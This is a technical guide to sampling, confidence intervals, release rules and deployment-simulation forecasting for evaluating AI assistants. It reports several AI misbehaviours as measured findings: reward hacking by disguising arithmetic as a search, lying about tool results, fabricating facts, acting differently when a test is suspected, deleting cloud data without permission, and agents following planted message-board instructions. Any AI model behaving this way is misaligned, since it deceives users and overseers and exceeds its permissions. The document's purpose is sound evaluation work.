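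Liu and colleagues gained more than the payments company would because they grouped questions by likely difficulty. Risk level works poorly for this because 97% of conversations are in one stratum. Suppose a cheaper model could split the routine conversations into an easy half with a 0.5% failure rate and a hard half with a 3.5% rate. Drawing 72% of the sampled routine cases from the hard half would reduce the variance of the estimated routine failure rate by about 17%. Difficulty labels written by people might not work as well. In their report for NIST, Keller and colleagues found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

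Proportional allocation is a sensible default when a dataset will be used to answer many questions, some not yet known. Neyman recommended it for that situation because an allocation optimized for one question can make the answers to others less precise than proportional allocation would.

### Why crossing the tags fails

The company also wants to cover three languages and three customer tiers. Combining these with three risk levels gives 27 groups, or about 37 cases each under equal allocation. If the tags are independent, the expected number of severe Tagalog enterprise conversations in a month is

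$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 0.3.$$

One such case would occur about every three months, and collecting 37 would take about ten years. A random sample of 1,000 wouldn't do much better, since 16 of the 27 groups have an expected count below one. The tags may not be independent, but the company would need many months of logs to find out how often such a rare combination occurs.

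Adding tags makes this worse because each one multiplies the number of groups. Tagging by ten regions, for example, would turn 27 groups into 270. Langfuse advises teams to record properties such as language and customer segment without trying to balance a first dataset on all of them. The company might decide it needs one reliable failure rate for severe conversations and another for Tagalog conversations, and cover severe Tagalog enterprise conversations with a few cases written by experts.

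### Matching each tag separately

A dataset can match the share of each language, tier and risk level without matching every combination of them. Shi and colleagues took this approach with Trace2Eval, their benchmark for coding agents. They wanted 300 candidates from 14,603 coding sessions tagged on six axes, such as usage scenario and user role.

Their algorithm first sets a target for every tag value. A value found in 10% of sessions gets a target of 30, and rounding makes the targets on each axis add up to 300. The algorithm then chooses one session at a time. It gives each remaining session $\tau$ the score

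$$\sum_a \frac{\max(t_a-c_a,\,0)}{\max(t_a,1)},$$

where $t_a$ is the target for the session's value on axis $a$ and $c_a$ is the number of sessions already chosen with that value. It adds the session with the highest score, updates the counts and repeats. Such an algorithm is called *greedy* because it makes the best immediate choice without planning ahead.

Suppose the payments company uses this algorithm and has chosen 600 of its 1,000 cases. It has 530 of the 850 English cases it needs but only 10 of the 30 Tagalog ones. Being in English would add $320/850 = 0.38$ to a conversation's score, and being in Tagalog would add $20/30 = 0.67$. If two conversations have the same tags apart from language, the algorithm picks the Tagalog one over the English one.

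Shi and colleagues checked the result using *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A distance of 0.02 means that 2% of the cases would have to change category for the two sets to match. The distance between the 300 candidates and real coding traffic ranged from 0.006 to 0.023 across the six axes. The distance between real coding traffic and 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in software projects, ranged from 0.23 to 0.79. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 13.8% of the real sessions that had a task label.

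The algorithm explains only part of this contrast, since any random sample of the traffic would probably have been much closer than SWE-bench. For a tag with two equally common values, a random sample of 300 would have an average distance of about 0.02. The distance would usually be larger for tags with many values, and matching helps most with those.

Shi and colleagues measured these distances before a second round of screening reduced the 300 candidates to 129 tasks. They removed trivial edits, simple lookups, duplicates, and requests that depended on files or systems they couldn't reproduce, while again trying to preserve the tag shares. Even if the final tasks match the traffic on all six axes, they are probably harder than ordinary requests, because difficulty was a reason for keeping them. A model's average score on the 129 tasks therefore doesn't estimate how well it does in ordinary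 use.

### What matching leaves out

Matching each tag separately can badly distort the combinations of tags. Suppose the algorithm's first choice for the payments company is an English, routine, free conversation and its second is a Spanish, sensitive, business one. If the log contains a Tagalog, severe, enterprise conversation, the algorithm must choose it third, because no other kind of conversation has three unused tag values. One such case in 1,000 is more than 3,000 times that combination's share of traffic. The finished dataset could still have exactly the right number of cases for every language, risk level and tier.

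A matched dataset may also be unusual in ways that nobody tagged. In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages on seven characteristics matched the whole country's. According to Neyman, the sample's averages on other characteristics often agreed poorly with the country's, and its distributions agreed even less well, including those of the seven matched characteristics.

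Neyman's main objection was that nobody could calculate the accuracy of such a sample without assumptions that only a much larger study could test. The greedy algorithm has the same problem because it breaks ties in a fixed order. Each conversation is either certain to be chosen or certain not to be, so the usual standard errors don't strictly apply.

A matched sample can still be selected at random. Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, describe a method by Frank Yates that starts with a random sample, then draws further units at random and swaps each one in only if it improves the match. More recent methods select matched samples with known probabilities. Matching increases precision when the matched properties are related to the outcome. If the assistant's tools affect failures, the payments company would gain more from matching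 on them than on the day of the week.

The company should probably estimate rates from random samples within a few strata. The greedy algorithm seems better suited to assembling a small, varied test of expensive tasks, where a random sample might miss a common kind of work.

### How much a small slice can tell you

Each slice's failure rate needs its own confidence interval. Suppose ten randomly chosen enterprise conversations contain no failures. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails for enterprise customers. If the true failure rate were 26%, ten conversations would still contain no failures about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10}$), so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 26%.

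An *exact* (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies this reasoning in both directions. A 95% interval contains every failure rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. The upper limit for zero failures in ten therefore becomes 31%.

| Slice | Failures | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
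| Sensitive | 10 of 200 | 5.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| Severe | 20 of 200 | 10.0% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Tagalog | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 0.8% to 22% |
| Enterprise | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better in small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval. For zero failures in ten cases, both give an upper limit of about 28% for the failure rate. The choice among these methods matters much less than avoiding the usual formula.

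The Tagalog and enterprise rows assume that cases are drawn at random from those slices. But in a 600/200/200 dataset, about six of 30 Tagalog cases would be severe, although severe conversations make up only 0.1% of traffic. The company therefore has to apply the risk weights within the Tagalog slice too, and a weighted rate needs a different interval from the ones above.

### Several cases from one customer

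Intervals are also too narrow when the cases aren't independent. Suppose the 200 severe conversations come from 40 customers with five each. A customer who describes every problem in the same confusing way may cause the same failure five times. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance. For groups of equal size $m$, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same customer. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. The 200 cases are then worth about 67 independent ones, and the standard error of the severe failure rate rises from 2.1 to 3.7 points.

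In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect in existing benchmarks by calculating *clustered* standard errors, which allow for related questions. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Translating 100 payments cases into Spanish and Tagalog would likewise produce 300 prompts that can't be treated as 300 independent cases.

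Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered errors from a table of individual results, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula was unreliable in small datasets. Using at most one conversation from each customer is often simpler. This gives frequent customers too little influence on the results, so the company should weight each selected conversation by how many conversations that customer had.

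### False alarms from checking many slices

Once the cases have tags, it's easy to check every slice for a significant change. If the new model is really no different from the old one, each test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one is 37%, and with 27 it is 75%. (The payments company's slices overlap, so its exact figures would differ.)

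The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so the test for each of nine slices would use a 0.56% threshold. This prevents most false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect, especially in small slices. A better approach is to name a few important slices before the test and treat surprises elsewhere as leads. If Spanish business conversations look unexpectedly bad, the company can draw new ones and test those, since the cases that raised the suspicion can't also confirm it.

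### When the average improves and a slice gets worse

Suppose the old model fails in 2% of routine conversations, 5% of sensitive ones and 10% of severe ones, as before. The new model fails in 1.5% of routine conversations and 15% of severe ones, and its failure rate in sensitive ones is unchanged. Its overall failure rate falls from 2.1% to 1.6%. Each month there are 4,850 fewer routine failures and 50 more severe ones. If a severe failure is 100 times as bad as a routine one, the new model does slightly more harm despite its lower overall failure rate.

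Mixed changes of this kind are common. Shi and colleagues gave coding agents feedback on their work and a second attempt. Fable 5, an Anthropic model running in Claude Code, raised its average score by 4.95 points on the second attempt but scored lower on 34 of the 129 tasks. Some of those drops may have come from inconsistent grading rather than worse code.

Running both models on the same cases makes it easier to detect when a slice has gotten worse. Suppose the old model fails 20 of the 200 severe cases and the new one fails 30, including 15 that the old model also failed. The failure rate has risen by 5 points. If the company treated the results as two separate samples, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the increase could easily be chance. Miller recommends calculating the difference case by case. The models disagree on only 20 cases, and the new one is worse on 15, so the standard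 error falls to 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the increase is then about 0.7 to 9.3 points.

### Borrowing information from other slices

A slice with ten cases has a very wide interval on its own, but results from other slices may help. *Partial pooling* combines a slice's own results with the general pattern, relying more on the slice's results when it has more cases. Keller and colleagues do something similar for individual questions with *generalized linear mixed models*, a kind of regression. A version for the payments assistant might be

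$$\log\frac{p_{is}}{1-p_{is}} = \mu + u_s + v_i .$$

Here $p_{is}$ is the chance of failure on case $i$ in slice $s$, $\mu$ is the general level, $u_s$ is how far the slice departs from that level, and $v_i$ is the difficulty of the case. The model treats the $u_s$ as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. If most slices have similar failure rates, the distribution is narrow, and the model pulls its estimates for unusual slices strongly towards the rest.

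Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models' results on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions that can be only partly checked against the data. *DEPART* (2026) uses a related model for results across languages, partly because many combinations of language and benchmark had only one result.

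The arithmetic is easier to see in a simpler version. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each group's reliability with a beta distribution, which in effect adds some imaginary earlier cases to the real ones. Suppose the other slices suggest a failure rate of 4%, with the strength of 50 cases. That adds two failures in 50 cases to every slice. If 6 of 30 Tagalog cases fail, the pooled estimate is

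$$\frac{2+6}{50+30}=10\%,$$

half the measured rate of 20%. An enterprise slice with no failures in ten cases gets an estimate of 3.3%, which is more believable than zero. A routine slice with 12 failures in 600 moves only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

If Tagalog is like the other slices and the six failures were mostly bad luck, 10% is the better estimate. But if the assistant is much worse in Tagalog, pooling hides half the problem. The same concern comes up in hospital statistics, where *Fixed Effects Modelling for Provider Mortality Outcomes* notes warnings that this kind of pooling can make hospitals' performance look more alike than it is.

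Pooling is most dangerous when there is already reason to expect a slice to differ, as with Tagalog and severe conversations. The company could build that reason into the model, for example by giving Tagalog its own average or by pooling severe slices only with one another. It should also report the unpooled result. If the pooled and unpooled results lead to different decisions, the company needs more cases from that slice.

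### Release rules

A release rule should state in advance which results would stop the company from switching models. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this for product changes. At least one *success metric* must improve, and every *guardrail metric* must pass a *non-inferiority test*, meaning the data must rule out a decline larger than a chosen margin.

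For small slices, a rule that only forbids a "statistically significant" decline would be much weaker than a non-inferiority test. With ten enterprise cases, even a serious decline would rarely be significant, so the company could pass by collecting too little data, whereas it would usually fail a non-inferiority test with so few cases.

Requiring every guardrail to pass also changes how to allow for multiple tests. A new model that is unacceptably bad in one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test, however many other tests there are, so Schultzberg and colleagues don't correct the significance level for guardrails. However, adding guardrails makes it more likely that a good model will be rejected. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. Raising that to at least 80% requires a 95%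 chance of passing each one.

If the payments company wants to switch because the new model is cheaper, cost can be the success metric and failure rates the guardrails. If the models' true failure rates are equal and the models disagree on a share $d$ of cases, the number of independent cases needed for a margin $m$ is roughly $10.8\,d/m^2$. This allows a 5% chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin and a 5% chance of rejecting one that is no worse. The shares in the table are guesses that the company could improve with a pilot.

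| Guardrail | Largest acceptable increase in failure rate | Share of cases on which the models disagree | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 point | 2.5% | 2,700 |
| Severe | 5 points | 10% | 430 |
| Tagalog | 3 points | 5% | 600 |
| Enterprise | 3 points | 4% | 480 |

The total is about 4,200 cases, or somewhat fewer if some cases count towards two guardrails. Doubling every margin would reduce the total to about 1,050, close to the company's budget, but the guardrails would then not reliably stop a release that raised the severe failure rate from 10% to almost 20%. The company could instead pay for more grading, or keep the old model for enterprise customers until it has enough cases from them.

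The routine guardrail covers most of the traffic, but the rule should also limit the overall weighted failure rate, because small increases in several groups can add up. It should set fixed maximum rates too. Otherwise, five successive models could each be half a point worse than the last, and all might pass. Spotify's rule partly addresses this with separate *deterioration tests*, which can block a clearly worse change even if the decline is within the margin.

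A company could avoid separate limits by combining everything into one score, such as total harm with each severe failure counted as 100 routine ones. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that such scores require long research and broad agreement within a company, and can be hard to interpret. The payments company's decision would also depend heavily on the weight it chose. In the earlier example, the new model looks worse with a weight of 100 but better with a weight of 90. A limit on severe failures also involves a judgement, but the fraud team can understand and challenge it before anyone sees the results.

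## Checking whether the dataset predicts deployment

Under its release rule, the payments company uses last month's conversations to judge how a model will treat next month's customers. It can test that inference by recording the failure rates it expects, switching models and then measuring the actual rates. OpenAI does this with a method it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues describe the method in full, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a shorter account.

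### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. Sample recent conversations. The evaluators pick user messages at random from the current model's traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers each prefix under conditions as close to real use as the evaluators can manage.
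3. Audit the new replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the graders and the forecasts. The evaluators add any new misbehaviour to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. Measure again after release. They apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic.

Suppose a customer sent the payments assistant three messages about a missing refund, and the sample includes the second one. The new model sees the first message, the old model's reply, and the second message, then writes its own reply. The evaluators can't use the customer's third message, because the customer was answering the old model's second reply. Each case therefore tests a single reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

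Freezing the graders prevents changes in grading from affecting the measured rate. But a forecast can look accurate even if the grader is poor. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast may match the measured rate perfectly, even though each is half the true rate.

### A failure that nobody had listed

A list of graders can't measure a failure that its makers haven't thought of. For example, GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in the browser and presented it as a search, which OpenAI named *calculator hacking*. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model does what earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

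Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment and ran their automated audit on the results. They concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This was the only significant new form of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the period they studied, so they had only one case to test. They call the result limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. They also knew about the behaviour before they ran the audit.

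The payments company could use an audit in the same way. A new model might start telling customers "I've checked with your bank" when it cannot contact a bank. Someone reading a few hundred simulated replies could notice this, even if none of the company's graders tested for it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned the content of replies, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm. Most of the others concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

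The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind to the results, though not made entirely before release.

Across forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, a forecaster who knew only which were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

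Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test for the simulation. For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the prompts in OpenAI's challenge set. Across three changes of model, that gives 27 comparisons.

| Actual change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenge prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
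| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better when the change was large. The challenge prompts had six misses in that row, and three were for extremism. Every model had scored zero failures there, so the prompts couldn't indicate a direction. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

However, a company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how often forecasts of a large change are right. The published rates imply that the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

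Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that every rate will stay the same as under GPT-5.2. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ real replies, a forecast rate of $p$ gets the score

$$-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}.$$

A lower score means the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$), so the study gives no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall. The simulation had a smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is partly inevitable, because assuming no change works well when little changes.

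The average score depends heavily on a few categories. The table gives three of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had forecast. For the other two categories, the simulation forecast a large fall, but the rates rose. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average score, but choosing which categories to drop after seeing the results would make the test worthless.

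To forecast rates from the challenge prompts, the researchers had fitted a line relating each category's earlier challenge scores to its earlier real rates. The simulation's blind forecasts beat these estimates in eight of nine categories ($p = 0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a programming error that had made the challenge-prompt estimates less accurate. With the error corrected, the simulation beat them in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), and the researchers caution against treating this result as confirmed. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. Correcting that error raised the first test's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

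The simulation seems useful for warning of large changes, but it isn't accurate enough to settle small differences. If it suggested that the payments model would triple its failures on blocked accounts, the company should read those replies before switching. The company shouldn't rely on a forecast alone to show that a rate will stay within a one-point margin. Any record of such forecasts will also be incomplete, because when a forecast stops a release, nobody finds out whether it was right.

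### When the test environment is wrong

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed or because the test didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic after release. Let $r(5.4)$ be a misbehaviour's real rate under GPT-5.4, and let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be its simulated rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The error in the forecast is then

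$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4's simulated and real behaviour on its own traffic, so it measures errors in the test environment. The second factor changes only the source of the prefixes, with the model and environment held fixed, and can partly cancel the first.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

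Before releasing a new model, a company can look for errors in the environment by running its current model on that model's own traffic. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had missed nearly all of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, so the result warrants some caution even after the repairs.

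Suppose the payments company's current model fails in 2.1% of real conversations, but in 3.0% when the company replays them. The new model fails in 2.4% of the replays. Comparing the two replay rates shows that the new model fails a fifth less often, which suggests a real failure rate of about 1.7%. Comparing 2.4% with 2.1% would make the new model look worse. OpenAI now compares simulations with each other for this reason. The correction works only if the faulty replay environment changes both models' failure rates by the same factor, so the company should still find out why its replays produce too many failures.

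### Simulating tools

Replays are hardest when the model can act. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in a session, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Evaluators can't simply run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. For example, a replay of the payments assistant could issue real refunds.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools by writing what each would have returned. They tried this on coding sessions from OpenAI's staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator could read the original session and run commands in a copy of the code from the session's date. It could also look up tool results from other sessions and read from network services without changing anything.

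To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons at first, and in 49.5% once the simulator had all of these aids. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A stronger judge may notice more differences, and the newer models may also stray further from the original session, leaving the simulator to invent more of the results.

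It matters more that the simulation produces the right rates than that a judge mistakes it for real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI's simulation also indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that were seriously objectionable, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When the company monitored real use by its staff, it found increases of similar size.

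### Whether the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its measured failure rate will be misleadingly low. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because most of them don't look like tests.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any mention of how someone would grade or monitor it. The conventional tests ranged from a mathematics competition to scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

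| Sign of recognition | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The conventional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. The separate copy identified every SWE-bench task as a test, yet the original model's reasoning on those tasks never mentioned being in an alignment test.

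Signs of suspicion were slightly rarer in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that simulations without realistic tools contain fewer such surprises.

Newer models may be better at recognising evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. It still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, but doesn't rule it out, because the exclusion covers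 only suspicions that a model wrote down. In the same report, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become less informative about its misbehaviour.

### What changes after sampling

Even a perfect replay only reproduces past conversations. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

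Some changes in usage are regular. Anthropic found that personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a dataset drawn only from weekdays would underrepresent them. Suppose an assistant with this mix fails in 4% of personal conversations and 2% of the others. Its failure rate is 2.7% on weekdays and about 3.0% at weekends. If every day is equally busy, the rate for the whole week is 2.8%, and the weekday dataset would underestimate it by about 0.1 points. The shift would matter more to a team studying medical questions, which become more common at weekends.

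Rare topics can change much more. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If questions about tax documents normally make up 0.5% of the payments assistant's traffic, a random sample of 1,000 would include about five on a normal day and 40 on a day with the same eightfold rise. Anthropic's earlier reports each used data from a single week, but the company now samples continuously, which lets it see such peaks.

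The users change as well. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to school holidays and part to new, more casual users. It also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was still about 4 points after controlling for the task, the model and the country. People may learn to get what they want from a model, or those who got poor results may have left. Either way, an assistant's failure rate in its first month may not hold a year later.

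New features cause a different problem because old conversations contain no requests to use them. If the payments company lets the new model read photographs of bank letters, last month's text messages can't show how well it handles a forged one. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do or has access to.

Attackers adapt on purpose. Suppose ten customers a month find, by accident, a wording that gets the assistant to raise a transfer limit without the usual checks. If one of them posts it online, a thousand people might use it the next month, and failures would rise a hundredfold even though the model hadn't changed.

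A fixed set of attacks also tends to favour the newest model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts that automated attackers had designed to defeat earlier models, so the earlier models did worse. Nobody had yet spent months looking for Astra's weaknesses. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. In a separate test, the attackers could read each reply and change their approach.

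### Conditions that single cases can't contain

A long session gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 0.2% chance of being bad, about 1% of five-reply conversations and 10% of 50-reply conversations contain a bad reply. The risk may also grow as the model builds on its own earlier mistakes. A replay can start late in a session, but the earlier replies come from the old model. OpenAI therefore also tests its models in extended conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model says. It makes these conversations deliberately difficult, like the cases in a challenge set.

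Other failures occur only when several agents interact. After agents working on difficult cybersecurity problems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI began to test how separate agents find and influence one another. In one test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could reach a message board containing instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI has also seen agents communicate while working for the same user in the same session of its coding tool, but says its measurements don't yet cover this.

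The payments company could have such a problem without any agents talking to each other. Suppose the assistant is allowed to give a customer a $20 credit after a service failure. A grader who saw one such conversation would pass it. But if an outage leads 50,000 customers to ask for the credit on the same afternoon, the assistant could give away $1 million before anyone notices. To find this problem, the company would have to simulate the whole afternoon, with a shared budget and many conversations at once.

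### Keeping the dataset current

The payments company could refresh its dataset every three months as follows.

1. Draw a new random sample from the latest four full weeks, so that every day of the week appears equally often. Keep separate samples from known peaks, such as the December holidays.
2. Run the current model on both the old sample and the new one.
3. Save a version of everything that could affect the results: the cases, tags, weights, system prompt, tools, and the grader's model and instructions.
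4. Before changing models, record a forecast. Measure the real rate after customers have had time to get used to the new model.
5. Put cases from complaints and incidents in a separate *regression set*, which checks that old failures haven't returned.

The second step shows whether a change comes from the model or from the cases. Suppose the current model fails on 2.1% of the old sample and 4.1% of the new one, because customers have started asking about a complicated new fee. A candidate model fails on 3.3% of the new sample. Someone who compared this with the old 2.1% would reject the candidate, even though it seems better than the current model. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions too.

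Without stable versions, forecasts can also become impossible to check. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after publishing forecasts for GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates, and it promised to make such comparisons possible in future. Changing categories causes a similar problem. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its challenge-prompt tests for hate and harassment. Because the method changed, the report's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns shouldn't be read as a sevenfold improvement on the 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4. The payments company could avoid this problem by running the old and new graders on the same replies for one cycle.

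Someone should also read the failures behind any sudden change in a score. On OpenAI's challenge prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the score reflected requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

For the fourth step, Williams and colleagues waited seven days after GPT-5.4's release and then measured for two weeks. The payments company has far fewer conversations to grade, so it needs to allow for noise in both the forecast and the measured rate. If it forecasts 1.7% from 1,000 replays and then measures 2.5% in 1,000 real conversations, the 0.8-point difference has a standard error of about 0.64 points and could easily be due to chance.

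The regression set needs to stay separate because its cases were chosen for having failed. Suppose the random sample has 21 failures in 1,000 cases, and the company adds 50 incidents, of which the model still fails 20. The combined failure rate is 3.9%, although the assistant hasn't become worse. If developers then fix those 20 as well, the rate drops to 2.0%, and the assistant appears to have become twice as reliable while ordinary customers see no difference. The company should report the regression set as a list of failures that have or haven't returned. OpenAI partly does this by counting how often a new model repeats factual errors that users flagged in conversations.

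Developers will also want to fix failures they find in the random sample. They can copy those cases into the regression set, but deleting them from the sample would make its failure rate too low. Once they have trained or adjusted the assistant on these cases, its results on them no longer show how it handles new ones, so they should use the next random sample to estimate the failure rate.

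## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even if the payments company keeps its sample up to date, the sample may not contain the failure the company most wants to avoid. Suppose that failure is revealing one customer's account details to another, and none of the 1,000 graded replies does so. The measured rate is zero, but the assistant handles a million conversations a month, so even a very low true rate could produce many leaks.

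### The rule of three

Earlier, ten enterprise conversations without a failure gave a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. To apply the same reasoning to $n$ random conversations, we find the leak rate $p$ that would give a 5% chance of seeing no leaks:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

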